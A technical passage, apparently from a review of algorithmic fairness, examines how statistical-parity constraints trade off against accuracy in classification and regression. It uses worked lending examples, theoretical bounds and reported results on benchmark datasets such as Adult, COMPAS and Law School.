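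Guessing each person's group treats someone who is 51% likely to belong to a group the same as someone who is 99% likely. Δ keeps this difference, so a model based on accurate probabilities can reach parity between the real groups without knowing anyone's group. The developer still needs group labels in the training data to estimate those probabilities. If an imperfect label, such as an outdated record of ethnicity, is available at prediction time, Generali Lince and colleagues treat it as another feature. The model is then group-aware if the label is always right, and group-blind if the label adds nothing to the other features.

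## The cost in classification

A regression model can close the gap between groups' average predictions by moving every score a little. A lender's decisions are either yes or no, so a group's average decision is its selection rate, and the lender can change that rate only by reversing its decisions on some applicants.

Reversing a decision adds more expected errors when the outcome is more certain. If a borrower has a 52% chance of repaying, approving the loan is wrong 48% of the time and refusing it is wrong 52% of the time, so switching from approval to refusal adds 0.04 expected errors. For a borrower with a 90% chance, the same switch adds 0.8. In general, reversing the best decision about someone with probability η adds ∣2η − 1∣ expected errors, which is twice the distance between η and 1/2. Reversing the decisions closest to the cut-off changes a selection rate with the fewest added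 expected errors, and most people's decisions stay the same.

### A separate cut-off for each group

Suppose group A has the higher selection rate, and training minimises

error rate + λ × (A's selection rate − B's selection rate)

Let N be the number of applicants and p the share of them who belong to A. The best rule for A follows from asking whether to approve one more of its members, who has probability η of repaying:

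1. Approval is wrong with probability 1 − η and refusal with probability η, so approving changes the error rate by (1 − 2η) / N.
2. Group A has pN members, so its selection rate rises by 1 / (pN) and the penalty rises by λ / (pN).
3. Approval lowers the total if 1 − 2η + λ / p is negative, which means η > 1/2 + λ / (2p).

For group B, approving someone narrows the gap, so the sign of the penalty changes and the cut-off is 1/2 − λ / (2p), where p is now B's share. The best group-aware rule therefore uses the ordinary probabilities with a separate cut-off for each group. If the penalty is on the absolute gap, increasing λ no longer changes the cut-offs once the selection rates are equal.

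Take 1,000 loan applicants, 800 from a majority and 200 from a minority, whose chances of repaying the lender knows:

| Chance of repaying | Majority applicants | Minority applicants | Errors added by reversing one decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 240 | 50 | 0.60 |
| 60% | 200 | 20 | 0.20 |
| 52% | 40 | 10 | 0.04 |
| 42% | 40 | 30 | 0.16 |
| 20% | 280 | 90 | 0.60 |

With a cut-off of 50% for everyone, the lender approves 480 majority applicants (60%) and 80 minority applicants (40%). A λ of 0.04 raises the majority's cut-off to 52.5% and lowers the minority's to 40%. The lender now refuses the 40 majority applicants at 52%, which adds 1.6 expected errors, and approves the 30 minority applicants at 42%, which adds 4.8. Both groups now have a selection rate of 55%. In total, reversing these 70 decisions adds 6.4 expected errors and raises the error rate from 27.3% to 28.0%.

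Changing the lender's decisions for only one group would add more errors. If decisions for the majority stayed the same, the lender would have to approve 40 more minority applicants, ten of them with only a 20% chance of repaying, which would add 10.8 errors. If decisions for the minority stayed the same, the lender would have to refuse 160 more majority applicants, which would add 25.6 errors.

The minority's cut-off moves four times as far as the majority's because the minority is a quarter of the majority's size. Changing the selection rate by one percentage point takes two reversals in the minority and eight in the majority. Two reversals at 42% add a total of 0.32 errors, the same as eight reversals at 52%.

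Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, prove that group cut-offs are optimal under any degree of approximate parity, extending earlier work on exact parity. Their result also allows the two kinds of error to be weighted differently. A lender who loses more on a default than on a missed good loan might start from a cut-off of a 70% predicted chance of repayment, and the penalty would then move the groups' cut-offs up and down from there.

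A developer who has a tolerance for the gap instead of a λ can use the method in *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng, 2022). The developer trains an ordinary model once, then searches for the single number that moves both cut-offs just far enough to bring the gap within the tolerance. If many people have the same probability, the best rule may have to choose among them at random. In the example, halving the 20-point gap with the fewest added errors involves approving 20 of the 30 minority applicants at 42%, chosen by lot, which adds 3.2 errors. No λ reliably produces this result, because any value below 0.032 changes no decisions and any value above it closes the whole gap.

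A limit on the ratio of selection rates, such as the four-fifths rule, also leads to group cut-offs, but at different values, as Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) show in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* The ratio in the example starts at 40/60, or 0.67. Approving 16 of the minority applicants at 42% raises their group's rate to 48% and the ratio to 0.8. This adds 2.6 errors, less than half as many as full parity adds.

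Developers can also build the cut-offs into training. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024) do this in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* by resampling the training data or by weighting errors differently in each group. For instance, a cut-off of 40% is best when wrongly refusing a borrower counts 1.5 times as much as wrongly approving one. With more than two groups, each group gets its own penalty weight, according to *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (Yang, Huang and Chang, 2025).

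### How quickly errors accumulate

Menon and Williamson show that the loss in accuracy from a fairness limit is the distance between each person's probability and the ordinary cut-off, added up over everyone whose decision changes. The loss therefore depends on how many people are close to the cut-off. If people's probabilities are evenly spread around 50%, moving the cut-offs twice as far reverses twice as many decisions, and each reversal adds twice as many errors on average, so the total added errors quadruple. The added squared error grows in the same way on the quadratic frontier in regression.

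The frontier is nearly straight when outcomes are almost perfectly predictable. Nobody's probability is then close to 50%, so each reversed decision is almost certainly an error, and closing the first point of the gap adds as many errors as closing the last. Menon and Williamson show this for a single feature. If the probability jumps from 0 to 1 at some value of the feature, the frontier is straight wherever there is a trade-off, but it curves if the probability rises gradually. The first steps towards parity can therefore add more errors when the model is better, because it leaves fewer doubtful cases.

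In either case, closing another point of the gap never adds fewer errors than closing the previous point did, because a lender can mix two rules at random. If one rule has a gap of 20 points and 270 errors, and another has no gap and 280 errors, using each for a random half of the applicants gives a gap of 10 points and 275 errors. The best rule with a gap of 10 points therefore makes at most 275 errors, so the frontier can't rise above the straight line between the two rules. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban prove this for a class of disparity measures that includes gaps in selection rates and in error rates. Menon and Williamson note that their proof does not cover the ratio of selection rates. Xu (2026), in *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier*, finds the same pattern for equal error rates, with accuracy and unfairness measured as amounts of information, but the frontier can be irregular if developers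 aren't allowed to randomise.

These calculations assume that the probabilities are right. If the 30 minority applicants with a predicted repayment rate of 42% actually repay 52% of the time, approving them all reduces expected errors by 1.2. Lipton and colleagues note that unrepresentative data can be a serious obstacle to estimating the probabilities well. Mistakes about a small group matter most because its cut-off moves furthest.

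### A minimum for the groups' combined error rates

Even perfect knowledge of who will repay does not make statistical parity free when base rates differ. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that if two groups have the same selection rate,

error rate in group 1 + error rate in group 2 ≥ difference in base rates

With base rates of 50% and 30%, the two error rates sum to at least 20 percentage points, however good the data.

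If 50% of one group and 30% of another would repay, a lender that approves 40% of each group must be wrong about at least 10% of each. If it approves 50% of each, it could avoid all errors in the first group but must be wrong about at least 20% of the second. For any common approval rate between 30% and 50%, the two groups' error rates add up to at least 20 percentage points, and the minimum is higher for rates outside that range. At least one group therefore has an error rate of 10% or higher.

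If the lender allows a gap between the selection rates, the minimum falls by the size of the gap. A 5-point gap lowers it from 20 points to 15. The proof uses only the groups' average predictions, so it also applies to predicted probabilities under mean parity, as long as error is measured as the average absolute difference between prediction and outcome.

The bound is a poor guide to overall accuracy, because it counts the two groups equally whatever their sizes. Suppose the group with the 50% base rate makes up 90% of applicants, and the lender knows who will repay. Approving 50% of both groups adds no errors in the large group and makes 20% of decisions in the small group wrong, so the overall error rate is 2%. Approving 30% of both would give 18%. Training that minimises overall error would lead to the first option, which puts all the errors in the small group. These errors are loans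 to people who will default, which may hurt the borrowers as well as the lender.

The bound also doesn't show how many errors parity adds, because a model trained without the penalty may already make more than the minimum. In the example with 1,000 applicants, the base rates are 50.7% and 43.9%, so the minimum sum of the two groups' error rates is 6.8 points. The actual sum is 54 points before the penalty and 57 afterwards.

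Zhao and Gordon tested their result on the Adult census data, where 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earn more than $50,000. They trained a neural network to predict income while a second network tried to guess people's gender from the first network's internal features, and they penalised the first network when the guesses succeeded. They tried several weights on this penalty:

| Penalty weight | Selection-rate gap | Sum of the groups' error rates | Minimum sum at that gap | Overall error rate |
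|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9 points | 27.5 points | 0.8 points | 15.7% |
| 1 | 11.3 points | 28.6 points | 8.4 points | 16.2% |
| 5 | 3.2 points | 29.5 points | 16.5 points | 16.6% |
| 50 | 2.8 points | 36.0 points | 16.9 points | 20.1% |

Increasing the penalty weight from 0 to 5 removed most of the gap and added 0.9 points to the overall error rate. Increasing it from 5 to 50 removed only another 0.4 points of the gap but added 3.5 points of error. That is far more than the minimum required, so the excess error probably comes from the training method rather than from parity itself.

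The bound also assumes that the recorded outcomes are correct. If 40% of each group would really repay, but biased records show 50% for one group and 30% for the other, a model that is right about everybody will still appear to have error rates that add up to at least 20 percentage points across the two groups.

### Selection rates, error rates and predictive signal

A lender might want equal selection rates and equal error rates at once. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, show how much predictive power that would leave. The theorem in the title is that no finite checklist of fairness criteria can certify fairness: as long as the two groups' data differ, a model can meet every criterion on the list and still violate another one. A further result in the paper concerns the trade-off between fairness and prediction. It uses three quantities:

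- **Selection-rate gap:** the difference between the groups' selection rates.
- **Error-rate gap:** the difference between the groups in the share of good borrowers approved, or in the share of bad borrowers approved, whichever is larger.
- **Predictive signal:** the share of good borrowers approved minus the share of bad borrowers approved, within one group. It is 100 points for perfect decisions and 0 for coin tosses.

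In each group,

predictive signal ≤ (selection-rate gap + error-rate gap) / difference in base rates

To see why, suppose the lender approves 80% of good borrowers and 20% of bad borrowers in both groups, so the signal is 60 points and the error-rate gap is zero. With a base rate of 50%, the selection rate is 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 20 = 50%. With a base rate of 30%, it is 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 20 = 38%. The 12-point gap is the difference in base rates times the signal, 0.2 × 60. The lender can shift some or all of this unfairness from selection rates to error rates, but can't reduce the total while keeping the same signal:

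| | Good borrowers approved (50% / 30% group) | Bad borrowers approved (50% / 30% group) | Selection rate (50% / 30% group) | Selection-rate gap | Error-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates | 80% / 80% | 20% / 20% | 50% / 38% | 12 | 0 |
| Compromise | 77% / 83% | 17% / 23% | 47% / 41% | 6 | 6 |
| Equal selection rates | 74% / 86% | 14% / 26% | 44% / 44% | 0 | 12 |

A penalty that equalises selection rates therefore makes good borrowers in the first group less likely to get a loan than good borrowers in the second. Closing both gaps completely would leave no signal. If the base rates differed by only 2 points, a total of 1.2 points of unfairness would allow the same signal, so the conflict is mild when the groups' outcomes are similar.

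On a graph of signal against total unfairness, the bound is a straight line from the origin. Every point on the line is attainable, up to the greatest signal possible with equal error rates. The lender can move down the line by refusing some applicants at random. Refusing a random half of all applicants in the first row of the table leaves 40% of good borrowers and 10% of bad borrowers approved, which halves both the signal and the selection-rate gap. Few lenders would want this, since it discards half the information they have. A lender who cares about the number of errors may prefer a point below the line.

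The frontier bends below the line beyond the highest signal achievable with equal error rates, and its shape depends on the data. Matsui Smola and Smola computed it for the Adult, COMPAS and Californian income datasets, using ten random splits of each. In all 30 splits, the group that was harder to predict had as high a signal as any cut-off could achieve, even with equal error rates, so any further signal had to come from the other group. The researchers also tested three methods that try to remove group information from the features before training, and most of the resulting models fell well below the line.

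### When the classifier may not use the group

Because of the 1991 ban on group-specific cut-offs in employment tests, many developers want a group-blind classifier. The three-step derivation above still works, but approving someone now changes the gap according to how strongly their features suggest each group. Menon and Williamson show that the best rule then has a cut-off that varies from person to person. With the measure Δ(x) from the regression case, which is positive if a person's features are more common in the group that is ahead, the rule is to approve when

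η(x) > 1/2 + (λ / 2) × Δ(x)

Suppose men and women are equally numerous, men have the higher average prediction, and λ is 0.1. A group-aware rule has cut-offs of 60% for men and 40% for women. A group-blind rule has a cut-off of 56% for anyone whose features suggest an 80% chance of being a man, and 44% for anyone whose features suggest a 20% chance. The group-blind rule therefore rejects a woman with a typically male career and a 55% chance of success, who would have been accepted without the penalty, and accepts a man with a typically female career and a 45% chance.

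Lipton and colleagues simulated hiring data in which men have about 11 years of experience on average and women about 5, and past employers hired on experience alone. Women also have longer hair, which has no bearing on the job. They trained a classifier on experience and hair length, using the covariance limit of Zafar and colleagues. The classifier selected men and women at nearly equal rates, but did so by favouring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience and accepted some long-haired men who would have been rejected on experience alone.

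Lipton and colleagues found the same effect with ordinary features, in data on about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science. Men and women had almost equal admission rates, so the researchers created a bias by changing a quarter of the admitted women's results to rejections. The features, such as country of origin and research interests, predicted gender only slightly better than chance. The covariance limit still changed 43 applicants in the test data from admission to rejection, including five women whose other features resembled men's. Employers can reduce the problem by removing irrelevant features such as hair length, but a relevant feature can also get too much or too little weight because it helps identify the group.

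Group-specific cut-offs avoid this because they keep each group's members ranked by probability. If a developer never raises the disadvantaged group's cut-off, no one in that group is made worse off. Lipton and colleagues prove that a group-blind rule with the same selection rates is never more accurate, and is equally accurate only if it makes the same decisions. On the admissions data, the ratio of women's to men's admission rates was 71.4% without any limit, and the covariance method could raise it to at most 77.6%. Group cut-offs raised it to 78.3% at the same accuracy, and to nearly 100% with accuracy less than one percentage point lower.

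Group-blindness explains only part of that difference, because covariance limits often leave selection rates unequal. Another group-blind method might do better. On Adult, the covariance method slightly lowered the ratio, from 31% to 29%, while group cut-offs raised it to 53% at the same accuracy.

If the features fully reveal the group, a flexible group-blind model can reproduce the group cut-offs exactly. Lipton and colleagues argue that such a model should be no less legally suspect than one that uses the group openly. They also point out that developers have a bad incentive to add features that predict the group, even ones unrelated to the outcome, because these can improve a group-blind model's trade-off. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) extends the concern to the wider system of incentives around a deployed model, and warns that rewarding irrelevant proxies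 may amplify the injustices the penalty is supposed to reduce.

A group-blind penalty can lead a lender to reject a person at a low cut-off and accept the same person at a higher one. Divol and Gaucher prove that, for some data, the best group-blind rules under statistical parity do this. Suppose that at a basic cut-off of a 50% chance of repaying, parity requires the lender to demand 62% from applicants with a certain background. At a basic cut-off of 60%, the groups' selection rates might already be equal, so the lender demands 60% from everyone. An applicant with that background and a 61% chance of repaying is rejected when the basic cut-off is 50% but accepted when it is 60%. When this happens, a developer can't train one fair score and then choose a cut-off freely, because at some cut-offs another classifier with equal selection rates would be more accurate.

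## Measured costs on real data

Full parity raised the mean squared error by about 2% in a model of Californians' incomes and by 90% in a model of crime rates in American communities. Theory explains much of that difference, because the excess error grows with the square of the gap between the groups' scores, and that gap was far larger relative to the model's usual error in the crime data. Reported increases in error also depend on the training method, the fairness measure and the quality of the original model.

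### Simulations with a known price

In a simulation, researchers decide how features affect outcomes, so they know how far apart the groups' best scores are. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* simulates 2,000 people in two groups of equal size, with average outcomes of 1 and 3, and splits them into three parts. The first part is used to train a random forest (an average of many decision trees) for each group, the second to learn how to adjust the scores, and the third to measure the error and the remaining gap.

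In the third part, a tolerance of half the original root-mean-square gap removed almost half of the gap and raised the error by about a quarter as much as full parity did. The quadratic formula of Wei and colleagues predicts a quarter, since (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25. They proved it for equal averages, but it works here because the two groups' scores have nearly the same spread. The pattern was the same in a second simulation, which widened the gap at the top of the distribution.

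A simulation with three groups allows a stricter test. The groups make up 20%, 30% and 50% of 3,000 people, and their outcomes average 1, 3 and 5. The between-group variance is therefore 2.44, which is the predicted loss of accuracy under full parity. If the widest gap between the groups' average predictions is limited to 2 points, the best model should raise predictions for the smallest group by 1.4 points, lower them for the largest by 0.6 and leave the middle group's unchanged.

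| Limit on the widest gap | Predicted rise in mean squared error | Measured rise |
|---|---|---|
| Half the original gap | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Full parity | 2.44 | 2.53 |

The measured rises are relative to the model with the loosest tolerance. At the halfway point, the smallest group's scores moved by 1.6 points and the largest group's by 0.5, also close to the prediction.

Another simulation shows that closing a very small gap can greatly reduce accuracy when the model may not use group membership. Generali Lince and colleagues generate outcomes as 2 × X₁ − X₂ plus noise with a variance of 0.25. Only X₁ is related to the group, and they vary the strength of that relation. When it is weak, their group-blind method pulls everyone's predictions towards the overall mean and makes large errors, even though the groups' average scores are already almost equal.

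The formula for group-blind mean parity, G² / E[Δ(X)²], explains why. If the correlation between X₁ and the group is a small number r, the gap G is 4r and the average of Δ² is about 4r². The increase in mean squared error is therefore about 16r² / 4r² = 4, or 16 times the variance of the noise, however small r is. Closing the gap completely requires giving up X₁, the model's best feature. A developer who tolerates the tiny gap keeps the feature and loses no accuracy, which is a good reason not to demand exact parity from a group-blind model.

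### Incomes, grades and crime rates

*Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* also predicts the logarithm of annual income for 207,019 working adults in California, using a 2018 census survey. The model uses gradient boosting, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. Its inputs are education, occupation, working hours, sex and five other features, but not race. The later adjustment does use race, so the complete method is group-aware.

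Before the adjustment, the model explained 58.2% of the variance in log income. The root-mean-square gap between White adults and everyone else was 0.19, or a difference of about 20% in income. Full parity removed more than 90% of this gap among people not used for training or adjustment. The share of variance explained fell by 0.8 percentage points, so mean squared error rose by 1.9%. Theory would suggest a small loss of accuracy, because for two groups a gap of 0.19 can add at most 0.25 × 0.19² = 0.009 to the squared error, and log incomes vary far more than that from person to person.

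The shape of the frontier fits the theory less well. With a tolerance of 48% of the original gap, the model should lose 27% of the accuracy it loses under full parity, but it lost 39%. Some of the discrepancy comes from small errors introduced when the method rebuilds each score from a person's rank in their group. The method skips this step when the tolerance is loose enough to require no adjustment, which gives the unadjusted model a slight advantage over the others. If losses are instead measured from the loosest model that went through the step, the figure falls from 39% to 31%.

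When White, Black and Asian adults were treated as separate groups, full parity lowered the explained share by 1.0 percentage points. The widest gap, which was always between Black and Asian adults, fell from 0.279 to 0.082. An analyst who compared each group only with White adults would have missed this gap.

Generali Lince and colleagues measured the price of full statistical parity on three older datasets, starting from linear regression each time. They split each dataset ten times into 80% for training and 20% for testing:

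- **Adult:** they predicted people's age, with men and women as the groups.
- **Law School:** they predicted first-year grades for 20,649 students, 85% of them White, and compared White students with all others.
- **Communities and Crime:** they predicted violent crime rates in the same communities as Ruf and Detyniecki, and compared those where white residents are the largest racial group with the rest.

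For a group-aware model, the predicted price is p(1 − p) times the squared root-mean-square gap. The paper's gaps and errors give the predictions in the second column:

| Dataset | Predicted rise in squared error, group-aware | Measured, group-aware | Measured, group-blind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.8% | 1% | 6% |
| Law School | 1.1% | 3% | 5% |
| Communities and Crime | at most 109% | 64% | 90% |

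The prediction for Communities and Crime is a maximum because it assumes two groups of equal size. Results on the first two datasets varied by about 2 percentage points from split to split, so the measured 3% for law students is compatible with the predicted 1.1%. The group-blind model loses more accuracy in every row, as the theory implies, although the difference for law students is within the noise. Both kinds of model left between 6% and 13% of the original gap in the test data.

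Generali Lince and colleagues compare their results with a looser upper bound, the squared gap without the factor p(1 − p). For Communities and Crime, that bound is 0.31² = 0.096. In the experiment they compare it with, the group-blind model's error rose from 0.022 to 0.045, an increase of 0.023, or about a quarter of the bound. The squared gap helps distinguish cases where the penalty adds little error from cases where it adds a lot, but as a forecast it would greatly overestimate the increase.

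### Accuracy on COMPAS and Adult

Lin and Booth (2026), in *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, study the case where developers have no group labels, even for training. Their method uses related features, such as age and marital status, to estimate each person's probability of belonging to each group. It then removes the part of every feature that these probabilities predict, and trains a logistic regression with a penalty on the relation between its scores and the estimated groups.

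They test it on the reoffending data in COMPAS, with Black defendants and all others as the groups. On Adult they use the more common task of predicting who earns over $50,000, with gender as the attribute. They also include a constrained model that knows the true groups:

| Model | COMPAS accuracy | COMPAS gap | Adult accuracy | Adult gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.1% | 17.1 points | 85.6% | 8.9 points |
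| Constrained, true groups | 67.4% | 12.2 points | 84.5% | 5.8 points |
| Lin and Booth's method | 67.8% | 13.2 points | 83.7% | 5.8 points |

On COMPAS, the constrained model closed 29% of the gap and lost 0.7 percentage points of accuracy. On Adult, it closed 35% and lost 1.1 points. These losses are fairly small, but the models moved only part of the way to parity, and in theory the first steps add the fewest errors. The COMPAS gaps are also uncertain, since the constrained model's gap had a standard deviation of 3.1 points over five random splits, compared with an average reduction of 4.9 points.

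The last row is not directly comparable with the others. Lin and Booth measure their own method's gap between the estimated groups, giving more weight to people whose group seems clearer. The estimates are poor on COMPAS, where they put one person from each group in the right order 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The gap between Black defendants and others could therefore be quite different from 13.2 points. Lin and Booth also say their method reduces the gap on Adult to near zero, but 5.8 of the original 8.9 points remain.

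Their simulations show more clearly why the loss of accuracy varies. In one, the feature with the most influence on the outcome was also strongly related to the group, and error rates ranged from about 10% to 30% as the penalty grew. In the other, the most influential feature was unrelated to the group, and error rates stayed between about 18% and 25%. The model can still rely on such a feature under the penalty, so it keeps most of its predictive power.

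A simulated classifier in *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* went much further towards parity. The ordinary model was right 76.7% of the time. Closing 35% of the largest gap in log-odds lowered accuracy by 2.1 points, and closing 83% lowered it by 6.5. Each percentage point of the gap closed beyond the first 35 therefore lowered accuracy about one and a half times as much, on average, as each of the first 35. The loss grew more slowly than on the quadratic curve, perhaps because the method chose its adjustments to minimise squared error in the log-odds, while the researchers measured accuracy by counting wrong decisions.

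### The Price of Fairness

The first broad comparison across datasets came from Berk and colleagues in 2017. Their penalties had different units in each dataset, so they needed a common measure. They defined the Price of Fairness as

PoF(α) = lowest error with at most a fraction α of the original unfairness / error of the ordinary model

The original unfairness is the ordinary model's penalty, so a price of 1.2 at α = 0.1 means that removing 90% of that penalty raises the error by 20%. The price is 1 at α = 1 and stays the same or rises as α falls. Berk and colleagues measured error as mean squared error throughout, even for predicted probabilities.

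| Dataset | People or communities | Smaller group | Outcome | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 32,561 | 10,771 | Income above $50,000 | Gender |
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | 227 | Violent crime rate | Race |
| COMPAS | 3,373 | 1,455 | Violent reoffending | Race |
| Default | 30,000 | 11,888 | Default on credit card debt | Gender |
| Law School | 27,478 | 12,079 | Passing the bar exam | Gender |
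| Sentencing | 5,969 | 385 | Length of prison sentence | Gender |

On the COMPAS and Sentencing datasets, the accuracy loss stayed small even when Berk and colleagues required large reductions in unfairness. On Communities and Crime and on Law School, it rose steadily. On Default, it rose for the group and hybrid penalties, which let differences between pairs of people cancel out, but changed much less for the individual penalty. On most datasets, the individual penalty reduced accuracy more than the others did. Berk and colleagues concluded that the trade-off between fairness and accuracy depends heavily on the domain, and warned against expecting "universals".

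The group penalty is a squared quantity, so halving it still leaves 71% of the underlying difference. Someone who reads α = 0.5 as half the disparity will greatly underestimate how much accuracy is lost by making predictions fairer. Because the penalty weights pairs, none of these figures measures the accuracy lost by simply equalizing the groups' average predictions.

Berk and colleagues found that using a separate model for each group, instead of a single shared model, barely improved the trade-off on most datasets and sometimes made it worse. In theory, separate models should never do worse, because each can copy the shared one. Berk and colleagues attribute the result to overfitting, where a model learns accidental patterns in its training data. The smaller group in Communities and Crime has 227 members and the data have 128 features, so a separate model for that group has very little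 to learn from. The theoretical result holds for the best possible models, but a developer with little data may be better off with a shared one.

### Two applied studies that disagree

In 2021, two research teams published large studies on practical problems and reached nearly opposite conclusions. In *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning for Clinical Risk Prediction*, Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah trained models on several databases of health records to predict outcomes such as death in hospital or a long stay. They penalised differences in predictions between groups defined by age, sex, and race or ethnicity. The penalties worsened several measures of performance within the groups in almost every case. Their effects on other kinds of fairness, such as equal calibration, varied by setting.

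Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani studied public programmes in education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety. In *Empirical Observation of Negligible Fairness–Accuracy Trade-offs in Machine Learning for Public Policy*, they report that they could make the choice of recipients much fairer with almost no loss of accuracy. This held across different programme sizes, years and group sizes.

Rodolfa and colleagues compared recall, the share of the people in need whom a programme reaches. A perfect model could achieve equal recall without making any mistakes, even if need is much more common in one group. Pfohl and colleagues instead penalised differences between groups' predictions. If 8% of older patients and 2% of younger patients die in hospital, even a model that could predict everyone's risk exactly would have to understate it for older patients, overstate it for younger ones, or both,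 to make the average predictions equal.

Pfohl and colleagues also tried penalties that compare only patients with the same outcome, and performance generally fell there too, so the fairness measure does not fully explain the loss. Their method probably contributed, because they added the penalty during training, where it can change everything the model learns. Rodolfa and colleagues left the trained model unchanged and chose a separate cut-off for each group. This is the most accurate way to equalise selection rates, and it has a similar advantage for recall.

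The limit on places also keeps the loss of accuracy small. In a made-up example, a programme has 200 places, and 200 people in group A and 100 in group B are in need. Choosing the 200 people with the highest scores gives 170 places to A, where 84 recipients are in need, and 30 to B, where 15 are. Recall is 42% in A and 15% in B. The programme then moves 40 places from A to B. The people who lose a place had the lowest scores of those selected, with a 47% chance of being in need on average. The people who gain one were just below the cut-off, with a 43% chance.

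After the change, the programme reaches about 65 people in need in group A and 32 in group B, so recall is roughly a third in both groups. The number of places that go to people in need falls from 99 to about 97. Precision, the usual measure for such programmes, drops from 49.5% to 48.7%. This drop would be hard to detect, because chance alone moves the difference by about 2 percentage points in either direction. Everyone far from the cut-off keeps the same result, and errors in their scores do not affect these figures.

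More accuracy would be lost if scores dropped steeply just below group B's cut-off. In the example, if the newcomers had only a 20% chance of being in need, moving 40 places would help about 11 fewer people, and recall would still be unequal. Rodolfa and colleagues found no such case in their programmes, but a developer can check for one before promising that fairness won't reduce accuracy.

The better study to rely on depends on how an organisation uses its scores. A city that can inspect a fixed number of buildings is in the situation Rodolfa and colleagues describe. A doctor who chooses a treatment based on a predicted risk of 8% relies on the number itself, so any penalty that distorts it can do harm even if the ranking of patients barely changes.

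### How measurements mislead

**Parity can weaken on new data.** With a tolerance of zero, the method in *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* left 29% of the widest gap between the three groups of Californians in the test data, and 17% of the gap in the simulated classifier. A developer who reports the gap on the training data but the error on new data will overstate how much fairness was gained for the accuracy lost.

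Part of the remaining gap may be chance. Suppose a test set contains a fifth of the Communities and Crime data, so about 45 communities from Berk and colleagues' smaller group and about 350 others. If both groups' scores had the same true mean and a standard deviation of 15 points, the two sample means would still differ by about 2 points on average. Measures of the distance between whole distributions have the same problem and can never be negative, so a small test set makes a fair model look slightly unfair.

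**A method that adds no error may also have done little to reduce the disparity between groups.** Its effect on accuracy therefore means little unless the remaining disparity is also reported. Generali Lince and colleagues tested a shortcut that guesses each person's group and then applies a group-aware adjustment. On the Adult dataset, it added no measurable error but left 85% of the gap. A softer version, which averages the adjustments weighted by the probability that the person belongs to each group, widened the gap by 10%.

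**Parity's loss of accuracy looks smaller when the ordinary model is weak.** A measure such as PoF divides by the ordinary model's error, which includes everything the model failed to predict. On Law School, the ordinary model's mean squared error was about 0.009, and predicting the same grade for everyone gave 0.0101. Because a constant prediction satisfies parity, full parity can never raise the error by much more than a tenth. The measured rise of 5% is roughly 40% of the model's improvement over a constant prediction, although rounding in the published errors makes the 40% uncertain.

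The same calculation gives a loss of 60% to 70% of the gain for Communities and Crime, and 1.3% for Californians' incomes. This share is easier to compare across datasets than the rise in error, because it runs from 0% for a model that loses nothing to 100% for one that has become useless. It also depends on how good the ordinary model is, so a developer should first build the best one available. Berk and colleagues acknowledge that linear models predict poorly on some of their datasets, where a better model might have much more accuracy to lose.

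Comparisons with weak methods can also mislead, because a new method can beat them and still be worse than simply moving the cut-offs. In Lin and Booth's comparison, KSMOTE, which balances the data with artificial examples, was right only 56% of the time on Adult and had a gap of 12 points, both worse than the ordinary model. Removing features related to race was also worse on both measures on COMPAS, with an accuracy of 59.5% and a gap of 18.5 points.

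**An approximate solver can add errors that parity does not require.** FRAPPÉ trains a small neural network to add a correction to an existing model's scores. With its strictest setting on Law School, the squared error rose by 52%, but 68% of the gap remained. A constant prediction would have had a lower error and no gap. Generali Lince and colleagues attribute the failure to unstable training when the penalty is large. An exact method on the same model reached near-parity and raised the error by only 5%, so FRAPPÉ's results alone would greatly overstate the loss of accuracy that parity requires on this dataset.

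Solvers can also limit an experiment in less visible ways. Berk and colleagues' software became unstable on large problems, so they used random samples of 30% to 50% of their larger datasets and computed the penalties from a random selection of pairs of people instead of all pairs. Comparing any result with the constant prediction, and with group-specific cut-offs where the law allows them, is a quick way to check whether a loss of accuracy comes from the data or the solver.

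**The benchmarks are small and old, and papers use the same dataset for different tasks.** Adult is more than 30 years old. Berk and colleagues use it to predict income, and Generali Lince and colleagues use it to predict age. One of these papers uses Law School to predict who passes the bar exam, with groups defined by gender, and the other uses it to predict grades, with groups defined by race. The two versions of COMPAS in this section have 3,373 and 11,750 records. Accuracy losses reported under the same dataset name may therefore be for unrelated problems.

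Estimates of the accuracy loss are also unstable on small datasets. For the group-aware model on Communities and Crime, the 64% rise in error in the table above comes from one set of ten splits. Another table in the same paper, also for linear regression, implies a rise of 127%. That is higher than the rise for the group-blind model, which contradicts the theory. With random forests the rise is 85%. It is safe to conclude that parity increases error substantially on this dataset, but the exact amount is uncertain. Lin and Booth's method has a similar problem on Adult, where the standard deviation of its accuracy over five splits was 3.9 points, about twice the average loss of 1.9 points.

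**Accuracy understates losses when one outcome is rare.** A model that predicts an income of $50,000 or less for everybody in the Adult dataset is right about 75% of the time and has no gap between its average predictions for men and women. The ordinary model is right 85.6% of the time, so enforcing parity can lower accuracy by at most about 11 points, even if the penalised model finds no high earners. Similarly, if 2% of patients die in hospital, a model that predicts survival for everyone is right 98% of the time.

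A penalty can push a model toward never predicting the rare outcome without much effect on its accuracy. Recall makes this easy to detect because it falls to zero for such a model. Log loss and squared error on the predicted probabilities also help, since they change even when no score crosses the cut-off.

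## Which outcome accuracy is judged against

Every loss of accuracy so far has been measured against recorded outcomes. These may be supervisors' ratings, hiring decisions or arrests, and the people who make them may treat groups differently. Researchers call this label bias, because "label" is the machine-learning term for a recorded outcome. If the records understate how well one group does, a penalised model can predict the true outcomes better than the ordinary model even though it matches the records less closely.

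### A 10-point gap in the records

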